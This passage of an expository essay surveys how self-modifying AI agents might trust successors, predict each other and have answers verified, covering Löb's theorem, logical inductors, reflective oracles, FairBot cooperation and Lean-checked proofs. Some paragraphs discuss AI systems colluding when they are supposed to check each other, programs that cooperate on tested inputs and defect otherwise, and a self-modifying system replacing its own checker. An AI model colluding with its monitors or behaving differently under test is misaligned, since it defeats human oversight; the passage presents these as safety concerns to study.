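This helps an agent that uses somebody else's proofs, but approving a successor that acts independently is harder. Weaver requires the first agent to prove a statement of the form "it is assertible that it is assertible that … the action achieves the goal", where "it is assertible that" appears κ₁ times. The second agent needs κ₂ repetitions and the third κ₃, each number one smaller than the last. This resembles the countdown from T₁₀, except that the numbers have no definite values. No ordinary numbers satisfy all the requirements κ₁ = κ₂ + 1,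 κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on, because a countdown from any ordinary number eventually reaches zero. But ordinary numbers do satisfy any finite set of these requirements, if the first number is large enough, so no contradiction can follow from them. All the agents can then use the same theory, and each can approve the next.

The drawback is that no agent ever proves that the goal will be achieved, only a statement that nests this claim inside an unspecified number of assurances. Weaver calls his system "admittedly nonstandard" and thinks the problem is unlikely to have a standard solution. He says that two earlier constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff are broadly similar.

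Ahrenbach proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that block Löb's proof by leaving out positive introspection, the principle that whoever believes something also believes that they believe it. Löb's proof uses the corresponding principle for T, that when T proves a statement, it also proves that it proves the statement. Ahrenbach shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, which include positive introspection, become inconsistent for agents who can think about self-referential sentences.

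An agent that acts on formal proofs cannot leave out positive introspection, because it holds for every theory with enough arithmetic. Ahrenbach's logics are meant for agents that are more like people, but they have a different problem. They keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that an agent knows every theorem. An argument published by the logician Richard Montague in 1963 shows that these two conflict. Let M be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know M". If the agent knew M, then M would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know M, which makes M true. We have now proved M, so by the rule the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. The argument does not use positive introspection. A logic of belief alone avoids the contradiction, because beliefs can be false, but it gives the agent no general assurance that its beliefs are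 true.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proof, but an agent might trust its successor without being certain. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, showed that a system that assigns probabilities to statements can describe its own probabilities almost exactly. If its probability for A lies strictly between two fractions, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

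The loss of precision prevents paradoxes. Consider the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half". If the system knew its own probability exactly, no value would be consistent. If the value were below one half, the system would know that the sentence was true and should assign it probability one. If the value were one half or more, the system would know that the sentence was false and should assign it probability zero. Under the weaker principle, a probability of exactly one half is consistent, because the system is certain that the value lies between 0.499 and 0.501 but never learns whether it is below 0.5. The result shows that suitable probabilities exist, but no algorithm can compute them.

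*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm with related properties. The algorithm, called a logical inductor, assigns every statement a probability and revises it at each step, as a separate program supplies newly proved theorems. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices must therefore eventually reflect any pattern that such a trader could otherwise exploit forever. For instance, if an inductor has not yet calculated some distant digit of π and has detected no pattern in the digits, it should give each possible value a probability of about one in ten.

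Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future beliefs. Even if it now considers a statement unlikely, it gives the statement a probability of about 95% or more on the assumption that it will one day consider it more than 95% likely. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, adds that this trust covers conclusions the inductor has reached by induction as well as by deduction.

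The inductor's trust in its future probabilities has limited precision here too. One example is the sentence "on a certain future day, my probability for this sentence will be below one half". If the inductor assumes that the future probability will be exactly one half, it correctly gives the sentence a very low probability, because one half is not below one half. If it assumes that the future probability will be extremely close to one half, it gives the sentence a probability of about 50%.

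This is the kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a prover, but it is not enough to justify approving a successor. The guarantee holds only in the long run and gives no date by which the inductor's trust will be reliable. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Finally, the guarantee covers an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs, and a successor may be a different system. *Abram Demski*, a mentor's page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists when one inductor should trust another as a research topic in 2026. One inductor would represent human progress in science and philosophy, and the other would represent the progress of AI.

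In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) turn from beliefs to decisions. They look for properties that "tile", meaning that an agent with the property has no motive to change it. They use the observation, which they credit to Stuart Armstrong and date to 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

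Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses a complete plan in advance, with an action for every situation it might meet. Such an agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because some other plan produces the same behaviour without the modification, and the theorem assumes that only behaviour affects the outcome. As Demski and colleagues admit, this involves no real trust. The agent decides everything in a single calculation, so no version of it relies on another's judgement.

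A more realistic agent decides one situation at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it should press red now, even though pressing green both times would earn more. To prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that problems like this do not arise. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to the agent believing that its decisions are good.

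They therefore assume instead that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice to whatever then looks best as by fixing that choice now. This requires the agent to know what its later self will find best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, allows the agent to be slightly wrong. If the assumption fails by at most ε, no self-modification looks better than the alternatives by more than ε. For no self-modification to look better at all, ε has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all possible modifications together. It is unknown whether any practical learning method achieves that.

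### Judging successors by evidence

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) doubts that an agent gains much by insisting on proof. If its goal concerns the world, the agent has to assume probabilities for what it will observe before it can prove anything about the future. Even a calculation from past observations assumes that the agent's memory is reliable. These assumptions are arbitrary, so in his view a proof about the world is no more reliable than a statistical estimate.

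Hibbard is right that the conclusion of a proof can't be more certain than its assumptions, but a proof still rules out mistakes in the reasoning between them. As with the pump, this helps most when the claim is about the program itself rather than what will happen in the world. An example is the claim that the successor still contains the check on each dose.

Hibbard also argues that agents could avoid the Löbian obstacle entirely. According to an estimate he cites, the universe can hold no more than about 10¹²⁴ bits of information over the next trillion years. Everything an agent needs to reason about is therefore finite. A theory about one finite set of objects can be decidable, consistent and complete, because checking every case would in principle settle any statement. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not apply to such a theory. The theory cannot express its own consistency,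 because that is a statement about infinitely many possible proofs.

Hibbard concedes that a real agent could not go through so many cases and would have to search for proofs instead. It would then want to know whether its successor's proofs were reliable without repeating them, which was the original problem. But finiteness makes the problem milder. For any number n, ordinary arithmetic can prove that none of its own proofs with up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. The logician Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that the shortest proof of this has a length polynomial in n, although it must grow at least as fast as some power of n, possibly a fractional one. The same technique can show that the conclusions of these proofs are true. Löb's theorem therefore does not prevent an agent from approving a successor that uses the same theory, if the successor acts only on proofs up to an agreed length,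 but the proof the agent needs grows with that length.

An agent that accepts evidence short of proof avoids the obstacle, because it needs only enough reason to believe that whatever its successor proves is true, not a proof of that statement. People are in this position when they train a colleague. Developers of self-improving AI have also moved toward relying on such evidence. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that replaces itself only when it has proved that the replacement will earn a higher expected reward. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper he wrote with Wang, Piękos and others, describes coding agents that edit their own code and choose among the results by testing them.

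Such agents usually build on the version that scores highest on a programming benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that a high score is a poor predictor of how well a version's descendants will do, so they judge each version by its whole line of descent. A high score is also no evidence that a version is safe unless the benchmark tests for safety.

Evidence is also weaker when modifications are frequent, because small risks add up. Suppose each modification has one chance in a thousand of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss. After a thousand modifications, the chance that at least one fault has slipped through is about 63%, and from then on a faulty system judges its successors. If every proof relies on the same assumption, the risk that the assumption is false does not add up in this way. The assumption spoils either all the proofs or none of them, and people can concentrate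 on checking it once. This is the best argument for proof in a system that will modify itself many times, and it does not require the proofs to be infallible.

### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita offers a more general reason for pessimism, which covers every algorithm that might check a successor, whether or not it uses proofs. He describes self-modification as a rule that takes the text of any program and returns the text of its next version. Let "safe" be some property of what programs compute, and assume that a program that never halts on any input lacks it. His theorem has three conditions:

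1. What the next version computes depends only on what the present version computes, and not on how its code is written.
2. The rule turns a program that never halts into one that is also unsafe.
3. The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, a property of what the program computes if some programs have that property and others lack it. The first condition ensures that matching in safety is a property of this kind, the second that some programs have it, and the third that others lack it.

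The theorem is correct, but it does not imply Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. His own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and the rule keeps the program's output for the input 0 but makes the next version run forever on every other input. All three conditions hold. Every safe program becomes unsafe at the next step, so an algorithm that always answers "it will not stay safe" is always right. The undecidable question in this example is whether the program is safe now.

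The conclusion is true for some other rules. For example, a rule could turn a harmless program that stores the description of a Turing machine into one that runs the machine and then opens a safe. The new version is harmless if and only if the machine never halts, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether such a program will stay harmless. But this is only HaltHarm delayed by one version, and people who build a system can choose a different rule.

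Gumbau Mezquita goes further and argues that a lasting certificate of safety is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. The hospital pump is a counterexample. Its proof depends only on the list of recent doses and the check before each dose. If the program can't change either of these, it can keep rewriting the part that decides when a dose would help. What it computes may then never stop changing, but the same proof covers every version. Löb's theorem doesn't block the proof either, since the dose limit holds whether or not the new version reasons correctly.

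He accepts that restricting the modifications is a remedy, but says that the restricted system is no longer general. That depends on what the restriction covers. The pump's rule restricts only the program's actions, not its reasoning. It is harder to say whether a fixed check could capture what people want from a system with wide responsibilities, which is again the problem of specification.

Developers can also have a sound checker examine each new version before it runs, and keep the old version whenever the checker answers "don't know". Gumbau Mezquita points out that if the new version starts work before the check is finished, it acts unchecked for a while. The system must therefore wait for the result. Developers must also prevent the system from altering the checker. If the system may replace the checker with any other that it can prove reliable, Löb's theorem applies again, because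 the old checker's theory cannot show that its own proofs are reliable. Developers could still permit a faster checker that provably accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, because proving that two checkers agree doesn't require proving that either is right.

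## Predicting another agent, or oneself

An alternative to proving that a successor will act well is to predict what it will do. The simplest way is to run a copy of its program on the same inputs. But a prediction is most useful before the agent acts, so it matters whether any other method is faster.

### Prediction and running time

No method can predict what every program will do much faster than running it. The same obstacle limits a gatekeeper that judges time-limited programs by reading their code. If a predictor never took more than half of a program's time limit, a program could run the predictor on its own text and still have time to do the opposite of what was predicted. A predictor that is always right must therefore sometimes take nearly as long as the limit allows.

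The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, uses the same argument. It states that programs with enough extra time can solve problems that programs with less time cannot. For example, if *n* is the length of the input, a program can solve some problems in about *n*² steps that no program can solve in about *n* steps.

Some programs can still have shortcuts. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time needs about a billion steps, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the total in a few. An observer may also need to know only one fact about the agent's behaviour. The proof about the hospital pump shows that it will never order more than ten units in an hour, but does not predict individual doses.

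The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that shortcuts for predicting a system's behavior are rare. According to his principle of computational irreducibility, as *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) describes it, simulating most non-trivial systems takes roughly as many steps as the systems themselves take. The principle is hard to test because a shortcut may exist that nobody has found. Zwirn and Delahaye made the idea precise in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). They call a process irreducible if nobody can compute its *n*th state without following the same path as a simulation, and they prove that no computation of that state can then be faster than the simulation. The definition does not establish which AI systems, if any, are irreducible.

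These results are all stated in steps of computation, not seconds. A system with a computer a thousand times faster than an agent's can run a copy of the agent and learn its decision long before the agent reaches it. To predict a superintelligent system this way, people would need a faster computer than the system has. They would also need to know the inputs the system will receive, which depend on the rest of the world.

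### An agent that does the opposite

A prediction can also fail because the agent learns of it. A program could be written to receive a prediction of whether it will press a red or a green button, and then press the other one. Anyone who reads its code knows how it will respond to each prediction, but no prediction it receives can be correct, however powerful the predictor. An observer who sees that prediction can still predict the program's choice correctly every time, provided the observer doesn't tell the program.

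Keeping a prediction secret does not help if the agent has the predictor's code and enough time to run it, because the agent can work out the prediction itself. An agent that must decide within a million steps cannot finish running a predictor that needs a billion. So a program may be able to predict every agent with much less computing time than it has, but not every agent with more.

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd argues that even a deterministic agent cannot in general know its decision in advance. If it simulates its decision process first, the simulation takes at least as long as the decision. If the simulation is part of that process, the agent must also simulate the simulation, and so on without end. Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free even if the laws of physics determine their choices.

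*Free agency and determinism* (2021) sets out the formal part of Lloyd's argument. He treats an agent as a program that answers yes or no, or never answers. No algorithm can predict all such agents, but if they have a time limit, an algorithm can predict them by running each one until the limit. Lloyd also writes that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computing as we do to make them. The argument from contrary programs supports a weaker claim, that some decisions are this hard to predict. Others may still be easy to predict, such as what a friend will order in a restaurant.

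An agent can also predict itself by committing to an action. If it predicts that it will press green and then sticks to the prediction, the prediction comes true. A system that announces its plans before acting could be reliable in this way, even though it has no general method for predicting decisions it has not yet made.

Even a contrary agent can be given a correct probabilistic prediction. Suppose the program receives as input the prediction that it will press red with probability *p*, and responds by pressing red with probability 1 − *p*. The prediction is correct if *p* is one half.

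### Programs that simulate each other

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers what happens if both players are programs with unlimited computing power and each knows the other's code.

If each player runs the other's program and responds to the result, player 1 runs a copy of player 2, which runs a copy of player 1, and so on, and neither ever chooses. No cleverer method of prediction can solve the problem. Suppose player 1 were certain to choose heads. Player 2 would foresee this and choose tails, and player 1 would foresee that and choose tails too, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out every other definite choice.

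Fallenstein and colleagues resolve this with an oracle, a source of answers that a program can query but cannot inspect. A halting oracle, which would correctly answer whether any ordinary program halts, is not enough, because it could help a player predict an ordinary program but not another player who also consults one.

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where M may flip coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the true probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

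An oracle can avoid the usual contradiction by answering randomly. Suppose a program M queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, M would output 1 only 30% of the time, so the correct answer would always be no. If the oracle always answered no, M would always output 1, so the correct answer would be yes. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle is consistent in this way for all programs that are certain to halt.

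In matching pennies, player 1 can ask the oracle whether player 2 chooses heads with probability greater than one half, and choose heads if the answer is yes. Player 2 can ask the same about player 1 and choose tails if the answer is yes. If player 2 chose heads more than half the time, player 1 would always choose heads, so player 2 would always choose tails, a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if player 2 chose heads less than half the time, or if player 1 favoured either side. Both players must therefore choose heads exactly half the time, and all the randomness comes from the oracle.

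These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose by asking a reflective oracle which action has the higher expected payoff always play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that, for each equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. In a game with several equilibria, the players coordinate on one of them only because they share an oracle.

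### Learning to predict an equal

Agents that cannot read each other's code have to learn from experience. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the other players and updates these probabilities as the others act. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that, in an infinitely repeated game, such agents eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives some positive probability, called a grain of truth, to the strategies the others actually use.

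This condition is hard to meet, because an agent's best response to a set of strategies may lie outside the set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the agents consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until a certain round or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best response always has the same form, so each agent has a grain of truth. But if they also consider "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

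Leike and colleagues' solution is the set of all strategies that a program can compute with the help of a reflective oracle. It contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set itself. An agent can therefore consider the possibility that the others reason just as well as it does, and learn to predict them if they do.

An agent that does not know the rules of the game may never learn to act well. If it believes that a harmless action could do permanent damage, it may never try the action and so never discover its mistake. For this case, Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Agents that do this eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. But the method requires them to experiment, and people would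 want to prevent such experiments in a system that can do irreversible harm.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplies one. Two people worked on both papers.

The assumption that all the players share one oracle is still a weakness. No program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can produce answers that get closer and closer to those of at least one such oracle, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. There are also many reflective oracles, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify assuming that all the players use the same one. They consider the assumption more reasonable for a single agent that predicts both itself and its environment,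 and perhaps for members of a common culture.

### The ideal reasoner AIXI

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, the best-known mathematical definition of an ideal reasoner. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and assigns higher probabilities to those with shorter programs. It revises these probabilities as it observes the world, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains another AIXI.

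No program can predict as well as AIXI, which uses a method that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. When a deterministic program generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones, Solomonoff's method makes only finitely many mistakes in predicting the next digit. Suppose some program P always did this well. Another program could run P at each step and output the digit that P did not predict, so P would be wrong every time.

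*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a hierarchy of oracles to measure how uncomputable AIXI is. A first-level oracle determines whether ordinary programs halt, a second-level oracle does the same for programs that can consult a first-level oracle, and so on. When the future is infinite and later rewards count for less, a third-level oracle is enough to compute the actions of AIXI as Hutter originally defined it. A first-level oracle is not enough, at least for some choices of the universal machine in AIXI's definition.

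There are two reasons for this. First, the original definition calculates expected reward on the assumption that the agent will interact with its environment forever, which is hard to verify. Second, AIXI may take either of two actions that are exactly equally good, but recognising an exact tie can require infinitely precise calculation.

Leike and Hutter's alternative calculates rewards step by step, without that assumption, and accepts any action whose expected reward is within a small ε of the best. This agent is limit-computable, which means a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on an acceptable action. But no program can determine in every case when the guesses have settled, so an agent that has to act by a deadline has no guarantee that its action is acceptable.

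This does not set a practical limit on AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the existing algorithms that approximate AIXI as still impractical, but says they suggest a gradual scale of intelligence, on which systems with the right algorithms can keep rising as they get more computing power and data.

### Programs that read each other's code

In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss. In games where both players can gain, reading each other's code may help them cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs: each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In the ordinary game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

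Now suppose that each player submits a program that reads the other program before choosing. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied this version and defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. For example, a program could cooperate only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1. But if one player adds even a harmless comment to the code, both programs defect.

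In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed that programs look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, instead of comparing source code. Their agents were not computable, because they could determine whether a proof of any length existed. Critch's version, FairBot, searches only proofs of up to *k* symbols. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

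When two FairBots meet, each seems to wait for the other to commit first, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all gave a wrong answer at first. In fact, both cooperate if *k* is large enough:

1. Let p(*k*) be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot when both search proofs of up to *k* symbols".
2. If p(*k*) has a proof of up to *k* symbols, both programs find it and cooperate. So if p(*k*) has such a proof, it is true.
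3. The formal theory that the programs use can prove this for every *k*, because it follows directly from FairBot's code.
4. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, under which a theory proves the statement itself. Critch's bounded version covers proofs of limited length, and it implies that the theory proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.
5. One general argument proves all these cases. Applying it to a particular *k* takes only a few more symbols, mainly to write *k* down, so for large *k* the whole proof fits within *k* symbols.
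6. Both searches therefore find a proof, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2.

To get 3 against FairBot, a program would have to defect while FairBot cooperates. But FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate, and we assume that the theory proves only true statements. No program can get more than 2 against FairBot, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium. The table gives the payoff to the program on the left when *k* is large.

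| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Cooperates with copies | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates with copies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Critch proves the result for any two programs that cooperate whenever they find such a proof, even if they have different code and search limits. The programs are computable but impractical, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with *k*. Each player also needs a guarantee that the code it reads is the code that will run.

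### What programs cannot prove about each other

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when FairBot plays its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left this question open in 2022.

The solution uses a symmetry. Exchanging the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. It also turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length, because the paper's formal theory treats the two words alike. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot's mirror image would defect even though FairBot had found a proof that it cooperates. That is impossible, so both searches fail, FairBot defects, and its mirror image cooperates. With Critch's payoffs, FairBot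 gets 3 and its opponent gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues also showed that a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect" will defect against everyone when its search limit is large. This corrected Critch, Dennis and Russell, who had written that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. If the program could prove that it will defect, then "if I cooperate, you will defect" would follow, because the first part would be false, and so the program would defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, this means that the program can prove that it will defect, and so it does.

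Other outcomes depend on proving that an opponent's search will fail, which may take a longer proof than the search allows. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof of up to *k* symbols that it will defect when it plays against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, so the search fails. The program therefore defects, but no proof of this fits within *k* symbols.

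Several outcomes therefore remain unsettled. Settling them may require knowing whether a theory can prove, in about *n* symbols, that none of its proofs of up to *n* symbols reaches a contradiction. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, this question is open.

The results are written in Lean, which checked every proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, which has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. To trust the results, a reader needs to check only ten definitions and the theorem statements, and to rely on an existing logic library.

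### Cooperation with partial knowledge

Agents may know little about each other except that they are similar. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions together with the rest of the world. When two identical copies of such an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither's choice affects the other's, so standard game theory recommends defection. But if each agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, it expects a matching choice and cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. Evidential decision theory supports it, while causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. The paper uses reflective oracles to define an ideal agent of this kind, so no program can run it exactly.

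Duclaux and colleagues tested how much programs need to know about each other to cooperate. They used eight short programs, including FairBot, its mirror image, and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each program received a signal about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The signal reflected similarities either in the programs' behavior or in their code. Transparency ran from 0, where the signal revealed nothing, to 1, where it identified the opponent exactly. The researchers also varied how confident a program had to be before it cooperated.

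For each setting they calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs had to be 80% confident and the signals were about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. When programs had to be 50% confident, the threshold was 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about code. Programs that had to be certain needed full transparency.

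These figures assume that, in the unsettled cases, the proof a program needs is too long for its search to find. If the proof is instead short enough to find, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

Cooperation between AI systems is not always good for people. Duclaux and colleagues use such cooperation as a model of collusion between systems that are supposed to check each other, and suggest that developers control what these systems can learn about one another. Their experiment supports this suggestion only for eight simple programs they selected, and they say the theory needs much more work before it applies to language models.

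They also prove that information about an opponent can be useless. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. If neither player randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such replacements could be possible if the players know each other's programs only from tests on certain inputs, because a program could cooperate on all of those inputs and defect on the rest.

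## Checking an answer against a proof

People who cannot predict a far more capable system's answer may still be able to check it. If the question is mathematically precise, they need a procedure that accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. They could not have found the answer themselves and have no reason to trust the system that gave it. Complexity theorists call the powerful, untrusted party the prover and the weaker party the verifier.

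### Certificates

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by giving two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent his Sundays for three years finding them, but anyone can confirm them with one long multiplication. The factors are a certificate, a short text that lets a verifier confirm an answer quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has such a certificate. The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover found it.

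A "no" is often harder to certify than a "yes". A list of 300 mutual friends proves that a social network contains such a group, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every network without one. If every such network had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that, whatever method the verifier uses, some networks without such a group have no short certificate.

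This is a claim about the worst case, and there are exceptions. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate, even though proving that a number has no factors other than 1 and itself seems to require a long search. Other certificates are enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives the same colour to some *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

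### The invariant subspace problem

The certificate for a theorem is a formal proof, which Lean checks with a small program called the kernel. AI systems have made such proofs much faster to write. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days.

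A case from December 2026 shows what a verifier gains from such a proof. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Such a space has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. A bounded linear operator is a rule that preserves sums and multiples and stretches no vector by more than a fixed factor. A subspace is closed if it contains every point that its own points approach.

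*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts the history of the invariant subspace problem, which experts had been wrong about before. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew the paper. Per Enflo posted another argument for yes in 2023. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that proves the answer is no by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. The paper came with a proof in Lean.

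*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the site Go Check Yourself independently checked the 3,753-line Lean proof by rebuilding it and running it through three checkers. All three accepted it. The proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so a verifier who accepts those axioms and trusts the checkers can be sure of the formal theorem without following the argument.

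People still had to confirm that the formal theorem answers the question mathematicians had asked. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine checks this. Even a small mistake in the formal statement would have mattered. For example, if it had concerned Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces, the theorem would have been true but already known, since Enflo and Charles Read had settled that case in the 1980s.

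Without the word "closed", the statement would have been false. If you apply the operator repeatedly to any nonzero vector, the finite sums of multiples of that vector and the results form an invariant subspace. This subspace cannot be the whole space, because an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space is too large to build from a list of vectors by finite sums. Go Check Yourself traced every term in the statement back to its definition and found the right kind of space, operator and subspace. As a test, the site also removed the condition that the subspace be closed, and the checker rejected the proof.

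### Reading the statement

Checking the statement was manageable here because Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, already contained the definitions. The same was true of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that a tool compared the proved statement with Mathlib's and found that they matched.

Other statements are harder to read. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system has proved in Lean, the essential definitions take up around 5,600 lines. The author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

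Xena also gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof and the mistake could go unnoticed.

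*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that Lean's default values can cause that kind of mistake. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. If the equation has a solution for every natural number, then *r* does not exist and the remark does not refer to any number. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean can accept the remark anyway. No algorithm can decide for every equation whether *r* exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem.

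Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithfully translating prose into Lean is harder than the halting problem. Their result applies to a translator who must handle every text. Someone with one question can write it directly in Lean and add a proof that *n* exists.

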